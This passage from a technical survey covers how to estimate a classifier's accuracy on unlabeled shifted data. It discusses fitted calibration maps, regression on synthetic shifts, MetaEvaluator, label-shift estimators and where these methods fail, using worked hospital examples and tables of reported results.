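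$$\text{accuracy} = 2\times\text{confidence} - 100,$$

on which all five hospitals lie. The source data happen to lie on this line too, so labels from one hospital would have been enough.

### The argument for calibration shifts

The argument for fitting on other shifts has five steps.

1. A label-free score is not an accuracy.
2. The score-to-accuracy map differs from model to model and from score to score.
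3. Source data give one point on the map, which fixes its offset but not its slope.
4. Labeled calibration shifts give more points.
5. The new dataset lies on the same map.

If all five are true, the fitted map turns the new dataset's score into a good accuracy estimate.

The four-patch example illustrates the first step: the collapsed predictions had a nuclear norm of 0.71 whether their accuracy was 50% or 100%.

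Guillory and colleagues found direct evidence that the map depends on the model. One of their scores was the Fréchet distance between a dataset's features and those of the source data. It looked uninformative when they plotted it against the loss of accuracy for twelve networks together, but the correlation was much stronger for ResNet-18 alone. They therefore fitted a separate regression for each network.

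The map also depends on how the score is defined. The meta-distribution energy of Peng and colleagues includes the logarithm of the number of inputs. A line fitted on datasets of 10,000 images would misjudge accuracy at a hospital with 2,000 images, because the hospital's score would be lower by $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ even if its images were equally hard.

Nor does the map have to be straight in percentage points. A straight line on the probit scale that Deng and colleagues use corresponds to

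$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\big(w\,\Phi^{-1}(s) + b\big),$$

where $s$ is the score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a fall in the score from 99% to 90% lowers accuracy from 97% to 78%, while a fall from 90% to 70% lowers it from 78% to 51%. The first fall costs about two points of accuracy per point of score and the second about 1.4.

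ATC provides the main objection to the claim that source data cannot determine a slope, because it chooses its threshold using the whole distribution of source confidences. In the earlier example with ten test inputs, average confidence fell by 9.7 points between source and test data, while ATC's accuracy estimate fell by 30 points. That steep slope came from the number of test confidences just below the threshold and required no labeled shift. Garg and colleagues also report that ATC without a fit did better than difference of confidences with a fitted line on new subgroups of Living-17, part of BREEDS. Fitting the line on the familiar subgroups lowered the error of difference of confidences from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's error was 10.2.

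The objection shows that source data can suggest a slope, but they cannot show that it is the right one, because checking ATC's estimates requires labels from shifted data. Labeled shifts can therefore be useful even to someone who prefers ATC, since they can be used to fit a map from ATC's output to accuracy, as with any other score.

Calibration shifts do not have to cost new labels. *Toward Auto-evaluation with Confidence-based Category Relation-aware Regression* (2023) describes the dominant solution as applying many different transformations to one labeled validation set. Each transformed copy keeps its labels, so one can compute both its score $s_j$ and its accuracy $a_j$. A regression model then learns to predict accuracy from the score. For a straight line, least squares gives

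$$w = \frac{\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)(a_j-\bar a)}{\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}, \qquad b = \bar a - w\,\bar s,$$

and the estimate for a new dataset with score $s$ is $ws+b$. Peng and colleagues use this procedure with energy as the score.

The slope is estimated more accurately when the calibration shifts cover a wider range of scores. Suppose sampling error makes the measured accuracy 89% instead of 90% at hospital A, and 81% instead of 80% at hospital B. One-point errors are typical with about 900 labeled patches at A and 1,600 at B. The slope is then 1.6 instead of 2, and the line overestimates accuracy at C, D and E by 3, 5 and 7 points. If the labeled patches come from A and E instead, and one-point errors give 89% and 51%, the slope is 1.9 and the line is off by at most half a point at B, C and D.

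*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) covers the general statistical problem. Several labeled domains contain both an outcome and a proxy for it, while the target domain contains only the proxy. The goal is a confidence interval for the average outcome in the target domain. For the hospitals, the outcome is whether the classifier's answer is correct, and the proxy is its confidence. The gap between outcome and proxy can differ between domains, for instance when lighting changes how a vision model behaves, so a correction learned in one domain may be wrong in another.

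The last step of the argument assumes that the shift leaves the new dataset on the same map, and the impossibility result implies that unlabeled data cannot confirm this in general. Garg and colleagues add that, in practice, a researcher needs to know in advance what is likely to change to choose or simulate calibration shifts that resemble the new one.

### Fitting on altered copies of the source data

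Deng and Zheng fitted their map entirely on altered source images. They wanted many calibration datasets with diverse distributions and the same classes as the training data, but very few real collections meet these requirements. They instead generated each dataset, in four steps, from a seed set of labeled images that came from the source distribution but were not used in training.

1. Cut the object out of every seed image and paste it onto a random patch from a photograph in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.
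2. Choose three of six alterations at random. The six were changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, rotation, and translation.
3. Apply the three alterations to every image, with a random strength for each image.
4. Run the classifier on the result and compute its accuracy from the seed labels.

The score compares features, which are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. For each dataset, Deng and Zheng computed the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features. The Fréchet distance between the training data $S$ and a dataset $D$ is

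$$\text{FD}(S,D) = \|\mu_S-\mu_D\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_D-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_D)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 at a new hospital, the distance is $4+0.25=4.25$.

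Across the altered datasets, the rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. Deng and Zheng then fitted two regression models to predict accuracy. The first was a straight line with two parameters that used only the distance. The second was a small neural network that took the distance, the mean vector and a compressed version of the covariance matrix. For $d$ features, this input had $1+2d$ numbers, so the network had information about how a dataset differed from the training data as well as how much.

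For digits, they trained a classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST and generated 3,000 altered copies of the MNIST test set, using 2,000 to fit the regressions and 1,000 for validation. They tested the estimates on USPS, a set of scanned digits, and SVHN, a set of digits from street-view photographs. For photographs, they trained on twelve classes from COCO and generated 1,600 altered sets, using 1,000 for fitting and 600 for validation. The test sets were images of the same twelve classes from PASCAL, Caltech and ImageNet.

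As a comparison, they counted the share of test inputs with confidence above a fixed threshold that, unlike ATC's, was not set using source accuracy. The table gives the true and estimated accuracies in percent and the root mean squared error (RMSE) in points.

| Method | SVHN | USPS | RMSE, digits | PASCAL | Caltech | ImageNet | RMSE, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | – | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 | – |
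| Share above 0.7 confidence | 10.1 | 43.6 | 18.1 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 1.5 |
| Share above 0.9 confidence | 7.0 | 32.9 | 25.6 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 7.0 |
| Straight line | 26.3 | 50.1 | 9.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 8.6 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 1.5 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 3.0 |

The neural network's estimates were within about 4 points of the true accuracy on every test set. The straight-line fit was much less accurate, with one miss of almost 14 points on USPS and another on Caltech.

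Deng and Zheng conclude that the regression methods, which have no threshold to choose, predict accuracy better than the fixed thresholds. On photographs, however, the 0.7 threshold had the lowest error of all, half that of the neural network. But nobody could have known to choose 0.7 without labels, and the same threshold underestimated accuracy on USPS by 20 points.

These early results cover only a few test sets, with each RMSE averaged over two datasets for digits and three for photographs. The photograph classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so one of the three test sets was not entirely new to it. To get more test cases, Deng and Zheng altered the three photograph collections with transformations they had not used for fitting, such as shearing. The neural network had a lower error than the line on all nine test sets, including the altered ones.

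The neural network needs much more data than linear regression. Linear regression gave stable estimates with as few as 50 altered datasets, as expected for a model with two parameters. The network did poorly with few datasets and outperformed linear regression only with many. It also needed more images in each dataset, which Deng and Zheng attribute to larger datasets giving more accurate feature statistics. With synthetic shifts, the extra data mainly requires more computation. If a pathologist must label every calibration dataset, even a few dozen may be too many, and using a network would be impractical.

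### Separate groups of shifts for fitting and testing

Guillory and colleagues asked whether a map fitted on one group of shifts would give accurate estimates on a different group. Their regression predicts the loss of accuracy. Let $S_T$ be a measure of the difference between the source data and dataset $T$, and let $\Delta_T$ be the source accuracy minus the accuracy on $T$. The regression $R$ minimises

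$$\sum_{T\in C}\big(R(S_T)-\Delta_T\big)^2$$

over the calibration shifts $C$, and the accuracy estimate for a new dataset is the source accuracy minus $R(S_T)$. For the five hospitals, with the difference of confidences as $S_T$, the fitted rule is $R(S_T)=2S_T$. Average confidence at hospital E is 22 points below its source level, so the rule predicts a loss of 44 points and an accuracy of 50%, which is correct. Without the fit, difference of confidences amounts to the rule $R(S_T)=S_T$.

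They sorted the shifts of ImageNet into groups so that similar shifts would not appear in both fitting and testing.

- Synthetic group 1 contained eleven corruptions, including noise, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression.
- Synthetic group 2 contained the other eight, including several kinds of blur.
- The natural group contained the six natural shifts on which they had tested the unfitted method, such as sketches and video frames.

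ImageNet-A was tested separately. The synthetic groups were not completely distinct, since group 1 includes three kinds of noise and group 2 includes a fourth, speckle noise.

Besides confidence and entropy, they tried several measures of difference from research on domain adaptation. These included the Fréchet distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, which they computed as the length of the difference between the two mean feature vectors. They also trained a linear discriminator to tell source images from test images by their features, and measured its success by either the area under its ROC curve or $2(1-2\times\text{error})$, which is 0 if the discriminator is guessing and 2 if it is always right. Finally, they measured how well a linear model could tell how an image had been rotated.

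The table gives the MAE in points, averaged over the twelve networks. The first three methods use no fitted line.

| Method | Fit on synthetic 1, test on synthetic 2 | Fit on synthetic 1, test on natural | Fit on synthetic 2, test on natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, no fit | 32.8 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Average confidence, no fit | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Difference of confidences, no fit | 4.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
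| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Difference of average entropies | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Discriminator, ROC area | 4.2 | 20.7 | 13.3 |
| Discriminator, error | 5.2 | 33.5 | 26.1 |
| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 | 18.9 |

Guillory and colleagues report the natural-shift error of average confidence as 9.2 points in their text and 8.7 in their full results. This table uses the full results.

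On held-out synthetic shifts, nearly every measure gave useful estimates, and the Fréchet distance was as good as the difference of confidences. On natural shifts, every measure from domain adaptation did worse than average confidence used without fitting. When fitted on synthetic group 1, the estimate based on the discriminator's error was worse than assuming no loss of accuracy.

The discriminator's failure shows why a high correlation does not guarantee a good accuracy estimate. Across the natural shifts, its measures had the second-highest correlation with the loss of accuracy, after the confidence-based measures, so a line fitted on natural shifts would have described them fairly well. But Guillory and colleagues had to use a line fitted on synthetic shifts, and that line was different. Replacing the line with a three-layer neural network did not make the distances good predictors. Deng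 and Zheng's neural network did improve on their line, but its inputs included the feature means and covariances, whereas Guillory and colleagues' network received only the measure of difference.

For difference of confidences, the benefit of fitting the slope depended on which labeled shifts were available. Fitting on synthetic group 1 cut the error on natural shifts from 7.2 points to 5.0, but fitting on group 2 cut it only to 6.6. Fitting on natural shifts raised the error on the two synthetic groups, from 5.8 points to 7.0 and from 4.3 to 9.6. Even after fitting on synthetic shifts, the confidence-based estimates for natural shifts were almost always too high.

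How a network was trained also matters. Some of the twelve networks were trained on altered images to make them more robust. Fitting on synthetic shifts helped much less for networks trained with AugMix, one of these methods, and for a network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, it made the estimates on natural shifts worse than plain average confidence. That network lost about 20 points of accuracy on the synthetic shifts, compared with 33 for the average network, but its 20-point loss on natural shifts was close to the average of 23. Calibrating on synthetic shifts would make such a network look more robust than it is. The same problem may arise with a tumour classifier trained on artificially recoloured slides if its developers also calibrate on recoloured slides.

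### The choice of curve and calibration data

Teams in the 2023 DataCV Challenge had to estimate the accuracy of two networks on 100 unlabeled test sets. Every team received the same calibration shifts, 1,000 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set made with Deng and Zheng's method. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe the second-place entry in *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation*. They tried several scores and several kinds of regression on labeled validation sets, which included newly collected photographs and corrupted images. The table gives some of their RMSE values in points. Support vector regression can fit a curve.

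| Score | ResNet-56, line | ResNet-56, support vector | ResNet-56, neural network | RepVGG-A0, line | RepVGG-A0, support vector | RepVGG-A0, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.0 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| ATC | 7.8 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| Fréchet distance | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 19.4 |

No regression method was best for every score and network. A line was best for average confidence, but a curve reduced ATC's error by more than 2 points for both networks, so ATC's output and accuracy were evidently not linearly related on these data. Neural network regression was the worst in every row, although it had been the best in Deng and Zheng's experiments. One likely reason is that here it received only one number per dataset, so its extra flexibility gave little benefit.

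The choice of calibration data made a surprising difference. Miao and colleagues generated a second collection of 1,000 altered datasets using the same strategy and refitted the regressions for ResNet-56. The RMSE of the Fréchet distance rose from 5.0 to 7.3 points, and from 4.7 to 8.3 on photographs from Flickr. A thousand datasets should determine the two parameters of a line very precisely, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The two collections probably differed in some detail of how the images were altered. The RMSE of average confidence rose only from 7.0 to 7.1 points.

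Averaging the estimates from five scores gave an RMSE of 3.6 points for ResNet-56 and 4.2 for RepVGG-A0, lower than with any single score. Leaving out scores whose estimates disagreed with the rest reduced these errors to 2.9 and 3.9. On the competition's hidden test sets, however, the team's final entry had an RMSE of 6.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the winner and 10.7 for the best baseline. Miao and colleagues had chosen their regression methods based on validation results, which may partly explain why the error was higher on the test sets.

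### Transferring the evaluator to new models

A map fitted for one model does not carry over to another, so a group that releases a new classifier has to fit a new map. *Learning to Evaluate* proposes MetaEvaluator, a system meant to reduce this work through meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that a new task needs only a little further training. Here each task is to estimate one reference model's accuracy on many labeled datasets.

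The estimate for model $m$ on a dataset is

$$\hat a = g_\theta(\text{SD}, c_m).$$

The shift descriptor SD consists of three measures of how far the dataset is from the model's training data, including a Fréchet distance. The function $g_\theta$ is a small neural network that all models share. The context vector $c_m$ is a list of 512 numbers specific to model $m$. If the map were a straight line, $g_\theta$ would be the formula for a line, and $c_m$ would contain the model's slope and offset.

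Training alternates between two updates. With $\theta$ fixed, the system adjusts each reference model's $c_m$ to reduce the error of the accuracy estimates for that model:

$$c_m \leftarrow c_m - \alpha\,\nabla_{c_m}\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the root mean squared error and $\alpha$ is the step size. The system then holds all the context vectors fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error on other datasets, averaged over the reference models. For a new model, it keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts only a new context vector.

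Adjusting the new context vector still requires labeled calibration shifts. The new model has to run on these datasets so that the system can compare its estimates with the true accuracies. The method avoids most of the fitting, and it requires no new labels because every model can use the same labeled datasets.

The calibration data in *Learning to Evaluate* are mostly synthetic. For images, an image-generating model changed the lighting, materials, camera effects, background or context of labeled photographs, and CLIP removed results that no longer matched their labels. This produced 2.5 million images, and a similar process produced 3.4 million pairs of questions and database queries. The total cost was about $950. *Learning to Evaluate* then drew 30,000 datasets of 10,000 examples each from these data.

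The table gives the MAE in points, averaged over five new models for each task. The row for similar datasets gives the error from estimating accuracy as the new model's average accuracy on the labeled datasets most similar to the unlabeled one.

| Method | Image classification | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Deng and Zheng's regression | 11.8 | 12.0 |
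| Average over similar datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The average over similar datasets uses the same shift descriptors as MetaEvaluator, so the 6-point difference between them suggests that learning a map helps more than finding a close match. The comparison with ATC is harder to interpret because ATC uses no labeled shifts and these test sets may have been unusually hard for it. Its error of 17.5 points is far above the errors of a few points that Garg and colleagues found on most benchmarks.

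MetaEvaluator also works for models that return only text, using a separate language model, BERT, to supply the features for the shift descriptors. On five such models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, MetaEvaluator's average error was 4.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the best alternative.

MetaEvaluator's initial setup takes about two hours to generate data and one hour to train. Each new model then takes one to two minutes, while two methods that need retraining for each new model take about three hours. Updating only the context vector also made the estimates more accurate. MetaEvaluator's error was 3.3 points after 3 steps, compared with 11.6 points after 12 steps for a standard meta-learning method that updates the whole network for each model.

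The shift descriptors measure distance in feature space, and Guillory and colleagues found that such distances gave poor estimates when the regression was fitted on synthetic shifts and tested on natural ones. MetaEvaluator uses richer descriptors and far more varied synthetic data, but the accuracy of its estimates still depends on how well those data cover the new case. Reducing the coverage of the calibration data to at most half raised the error from 3.1 to 5.2 points, and reducing it to a quarter or less raised the error to 6.8.

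The choice of reference models mattered as much. The error was 3.1 points when at least three quarters of the tested architectures were also among the reference models, and 7.5 points when fewer than a quarter were. The 7.5-point figure is more relevant for a model with a new architecture.

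## When a fitted line fails on a new kind of shift

Suppose a sixth hospital, F, joins the five invented ones. The classifier's average confidence there is 85%, so the line fitted on the other hospitals predicts 70% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 40%. This could happen if 60% of the patches at F showed a kind of tumour absent from the source data, and the classifier confidently called all of them normal but classified the other patches correctly.

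Hospital C also has an average confidence of 85%, and its accuracy really is 70%. No function of average confidence, straight or curved, can be right at both hospitals. Adding F to the calibration shifts doesn't solve the problem either. Least squares then gives

$$\text{accuracy} = 2\times\text{confidence} - 105,$$

which is 5 points too low at each of the original hospitals and still 25 points too high at F. The MAE over all six hospitals is 5 points with the old line and 8.3 with the new one.

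Real datasets sometimes fall on a line fitted to other shifts. In their 2025 comparison, Deng and colleagues fitted lines on ImageNet-C and plotted six natural test sets for DenseNet. With the nuclear norm as the score, the natural sets lay close to the line, whereas the lines for ATC and difference of confidences missed the sketches and ObjectNet. The plots for CIFAR-10 and paintings of birds looked similar. Deng and colleagues judged these fits by eye, though, so the plots don't give the size of the errors in accuracy points.

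### Easy images far from the training data

The line Deng and Zheng fitted to predict accuracy from Fréchet distance gave 79.8% on Caltech, but the true accuracy was 93.4%. They explain that Caltech photographs are easy to classify because they show a prominent object against a simple background. The photographs also look very different from the COCO training images, so the Fréchet distance is large, and the line predicts low accuracy whenever the distance is large.

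The line gave reasonable estimates on six of the nine original and altered photograph collections, and the three failures were all versions of Caltech. The alterations lowered the classifier's accuracy, but the mismatch between distance and difficulty remained.

One reason is that a distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Suppose a feature measures how clearly the cell nuclei stand out, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the source data. One hospital has sharper slides, with a mean of 2, and another has blurred slides, with a mean of −2. If the standard deviations are unchanged, both hospitals are at a Fréchet distance of 4 from the source data, so the line predicts the same accuracy for both. The classifier probably does better on the sharper slides.

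A regression that also receives the feature means can separate the two hospitals. Deng and Zheng's neural network received these means, and its estimate for Caltech was 89.4%, about 4 points too low. They suggest that some of their altered datasets already combined simple backgrounds with high accuracy, which would have let the network learn when to disregard a large distance. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The poor results Guillory and colleagues got from distances on natural shifts may have a similar cause.

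### New subgroups of known classes

Each class in BREEDS is a group of ImageNet classes, so a classifier might learn "bird" from some species and be tested on others. Garg and colleagues used this benchmark to test whether a line fitted on familiar subgroups also works on new ones. They fitted the line for difference of confidences on natural and synthetic shifts of the familiar subgroups, using a regression method that resists outliers, and then estimated accuracy on the new subgroups.

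The Living-17 errors given earlier come from the main figure in their paper. Their full results cover all four datasets and give slightly different errors for Living-17.

| Dataset | Difference of confidences, no fit | Difference of confidences, fitted line | ATC, no fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
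| Mean | 25.3 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

Fitting the line removed roughly half the error, so the familiar subgroups were useful for calibration. But the new subgroups followed a different line. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues found a large gap between the two lines, and similar gaps for the other methods. The same score can therefore correspond to two different accuracies, as with hospitals C and F.

ATC's advantage is smaller than the Living-17 result suggests. It averages 1.3 points, and on Nonliving-26 the fitted line was better. ATC was also used without a fitted line of its own, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with one.

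Subgroups can also cause trouble when they are familiar but their proportions change, and Yu and colleagues trace such failures to spurious correlations.

### Changed class frequencies

A line can also fail when only the class frequencies change. Deng and colleagues tested this by removing images from ImageNet-C so that class sizes declined exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. They used imbalance ratios (the size of the rarest class divided by that of the most common) of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. For a vision transformer, they fitted each line on balanced test sets and checked whether the imbalanced sets lay near it.

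Average confidence and difference of confidences stayed near their fitted lines at every ratio. The two scores that use only dispersity (class transport distance and the entropy of the average prediction) did poorly throughout. Four scores that combine confidence and dispersity (the nuclear norm, confidence optimal transport, SoftmaxCorr and information maximization) worked at ratios of 0.4 and above but became less reliable below that.

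Class imbalance can distort these scores. If a classifier labels every image correctly with 100% confidence, removing images so that the classes become uneven leaves its accuracy at 100% but makes its predictions uneven too. With 1,000 classes and equal class shares as the reference, its scores would be as follows.

| Score | Balanced | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
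| Entropy of the average prediction | 6.91 | 6.87 | 6.71 |
| Class transport distance | 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Normalized nuclear norm | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

At a ratio of 0.1, confidence optimal transport estimates a 27% error for a perfect classifier. The nuclear norm falls by only 5%, because it depends on the square roots of the class counts, which differ less than the counts themselves. Deng and colleagues attribute its resilience to its not assuming particular class frequencies, which is only partly right because the norm can reach its maximum only when the predictions are spread evenly across classes.

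The calculation doesn't account for all of their results. Class transport distance and confidence optimal transport are identical for a perfect classifier, yet only confidence optimal transport worked under mild imbalance. For this network, class transport distance was already less closely related to accuracy on balanced data, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.984 for confidence optimal transport, so part of its failure probably has nothing to do with imbalance.

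The test also does not establish that average confidence is a reliable estimate of accuracy under label shift in general. Removing images does not change the classifier's confidence in the remaining ones, so the estimate gets worse only if the classifier is more overconfident on some classes than on others. That can easily happen with medical data. In the earlier example with one yes-or-no feature, average confidence was 77% under label shift, while accuracy was 88%.

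### More varied calibration shifts

One response to all three failures is to include more kinds of shift in the calibration data. Deng and Zheng say that their method assumes that image transformations can approximate real variation. They name two cases that their data do not cover. One is a test set with entirely different classes, and the other is a test set of ambiguous or adversarial images, where accuracy could be as low as chance. They suggest designing calibration datasets that include such cases.

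*Learning to Evaluate* controls the variety directly by choosing which of five kinds of change its image generator makes. A mild shift uses one kind, a moderate shift two or three, and a strong shift at least three, including materials and either background or context. The best evidence here that coverage matters is the earlier result that error rose from 3.1 to 6.8 points as the calibration data covered less.

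Adding Hospital F to the calibration shifts made the line worse, because average confidence doesn't distinguish F from C. Adding a new kind of shift to the calibration data helps a regression only if the regression's inputs distinguish that kind from the others.

Suppose the classifier calls half of the patches tumour at hospitals A to E but only 20% at F. With $s$ for this share, in percent, the formula

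$$\text{accuracy} = 2\times\text{confidence} - 100 + (s-50)$$

is right at all six hospitals. But it would be wrong at a seventh hospital, G, where tumours really are rare and the classifier finds them as well as it does at C. If $s$ were 20 there too, the formula would underestimate accuracy by 30 points. Telling G from F would require yet another input and labeled examples of both cases.

### Richer descriptions of a dataset

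Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, argued that a single number, or even a mean vector, contains too little information about a dataset. Two datasets can have similar average features even if their images form quite different clusters. They therefore described each dataset by three sets of numbers computed from the network's features:

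- a histogram of each feature, which shows the shape of its distribution;
- the centres of $K$ clusters of images, where $K$ is the number of classes;
- the features of a few representative images, chosen by starting from a random image and repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen.

With $D$ features, $B$ histogram bins, $K$ clusters and $S$ representative images, the description has $D(B+K+S)$ numbers. The CIFAR-10 experiments used about 30 bins, 10 clusters and 100 images. With 64 features, the usual number for the type of network used, this would give 8,960 numbers per dataset. Another neural network then learned to predict accuracy from this description, using 800 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set as training data.

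To test the estimates, they collected 25 new datasets from the web. Twenty came from Flickr, one for each year from 2001 to 2020, and contained photographs found by searching for the ten CIFAR-10 class names. The other five contained digits of different colours, cropped by hand from images on Shutterstock. They also altered two existing natural test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and SVHN, with transformations not used for calibration. The table gives the RMSE in points, with the number of test sets in brackets.

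| Description of the dataset | CIFAR-10.1 (1) | CIFAR-10.1, altered (30) | Flickr (20) | SVHN (1) | SVHN, altered (30) | Shutterstock (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 11.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 1.0 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 |
| Fréchet distance, means and variances | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Histograms, clusters and images | 0.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 9.5 |

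The richer description had the lowest error in every column before rounding, but the gains were small. Compared with average confidence, it reduced the error by 0.4 points on Flickr and 1.5 points on Shutterstock. The difference between kinds of test set was much larger, with every method's error roughly four to six times as large on the web collections as on the altered sets. With a second network, VGG-16, the richer description's error was 1.2 points on the altered sets and 6.5 on Flickr.

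Sun and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that the synthetic calibration sets still resembled the altered test sets, even though the two used different transformations. Natural data are not always harder, since the richer description's errors on CIFAR-10.1 and SVHN were below one percentage point. But each of those results comes from a single test set, and CIFAR-10.1 was an attempt to reproduce CIFAR-10.

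They also used synthetic data to choose the numbers of bins, clusters and images. On the CIFAR-10 validation sets, removing any one of the three parts raised the RMSE by only 0.04 to 0.20 points, and adding average confidence to the description barely changed the results. The calibration data therefore seem to limit the estimates more than the description does. A regression trained on 800 altered datasets cannot learn how a feature relates to accuracy under a kind of shift that none of them contains.

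### Estimating class frequencies first

Deng and colleagues suggest that dispersity could remain useful under class imbalance if one knew or could estimate the true class frequencies. One could then compare the predictions with those frequencies instead of with equal shares. In the calculation above, this would make the class transport distance 0 for the perfect classifier at every imbalance ratio.

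The frequencies must not come from counting the classifier's predictions, because the predictions would then be compared with themselves and the distance would be 0 for every classifier. Moreo describes a better method with three steps, published in 2002, which he says works extremely well under label shift.

1. Start with the class shares in the source data.
2. Multiply each class probability by the ratio of the current share to the source share, and rescale each input's probabilities to add up to one.
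3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get new shares, and repeat from step 2 until the shares stop changing.

In the earlier one-feature example, the classifier gives a tumour probability of 75% when the feature is present and 12.5% when it is absent. The first average gives a tumour share of 65%. The next two give 75% and 80%, and the sequence settles at 90%, the correct share under label shift.

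Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, turn this idea into an accuracy estimator that needs no calibration shifts. They estimate every entry of the table that compares true and predicted classes. With two classes, the unknowns are the shares of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. In the one-feature example they satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
TP + FN + FP + TN &= 1, & TP + FP &= 0.84,\\
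TP &= 0.9\,(TP+FN), & FP &= 0.3\,(FP+TN).
\end{aligned}$$

The second equation comes from the unlabeled patches. The last two use the classifier's error rates on source data, which label shift leaves unchanged. The solution is 0.81, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.07, so accuracy is again 88%. The same four numbers give a precision of 96% and an F1 score of 93%, with no further fitting.

With $n$ classes the table has $n^2$ entries. Volpi and colleagues show that label shift gives more than $n^2$ equations, so they can build several estimators by choosing different ones. In their experiments under label shift, on both two-class and multiclass problems, these estimators tended to outperform existing ones when combined with strong methods for estimating class frequencies. They compared against methods including the nuclear norm and a version of confidence optimal transport that they had adapted to changing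 class frequencies.

This approach depends on how well the label-shift assumption holds. If the shift in the one-feature example were covariate shift, 65% of the patches would be tumours, but the three-step method would still estimate 90%. In Moreo's tests under covariate shift, LEAP did no better than assuming that accuracy had not changed from the source.

Volpi and colleagues argue that the type of shift can often be inferred from what causes what. Label shift is a natural assumption for a classifier that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, but not for one that predicts it from possible causes such as age and smoking. The argument helps when the causal story is simple, but is less useful when two things change at once, such as when a hospital has more tumours and also a new scanner.

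### Refusing to estimate

If a dataset is too unlike the calibration shifts, it may be safest not to estimate accuracy at all. Deng and Zheng suggested using out-of-distribution detection to reject such datasets, but they did not test the idea.

The simplest rule would reject a dataset whose score lies outside the range of the calibration shifts. The confidences at hospitals A to E run from 75% to 95%, so the rule would reject a hospital with a confidence of 60%, where the line predicts an accuracy of 20%. But it would accept F, whose confidence of 85% is in the middle of the range.

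A rule that compares features might catch F if the new kind of tumour produced unusual features in the network. It might also reject Caltech, which would avoid an estimate that is wrong by 14 points but could make a classifier with 93% accuracy appear to have failed. Neither rule could detect a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged.

A less drastic option is to report an interval. *Learning to Evaluate* lists among its goals an interval that contains the true accuracy with a chosen probability. One could build such an interval from the distances between the calibration shifts and the fitted line, but it would be reliable only for new datasets that resemble those shifts. The five invented hospitals lie exactly on their line, so the interval would have zero width and would miss the true accuracy at F by 30 points.

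Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, propose three estimators that return a measure of uncertainty with each accuracy estimate. Two build on methods for estimating class frequencies, and the third is Bayesian. All three were competitive with strong existing methods, and one often gave the best balance between accurate estimates and good intervals.

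These estimators also assume label shift, and their intervals don't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. In the one-feature example, accuracy under label shift is $0.7+0.2q$, where $q$ is the share of tumours. With 1,000 unlabeled patches and known error rates, the 95% interval from sampling error is 88% plus or minus about 0.8 points. If the shift is actually covariate shift, accuracy is 77%, far outside the interval. Using 10,000 patches would only narrow the interval to about 0.2 points on either side of 88%.

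## Estimates that use a second model or a second task

Average confidence was the same at hospitals C and F, although the classifier was 30 points less accurate at F. A second model could help only if it recognised some of the tumours that the classifier missed at F. Most methods that use more than the classifier's own outputs date from 2021 and 2022, and researchers first tested them on the networks of that time.

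### Disagreement between two training runs

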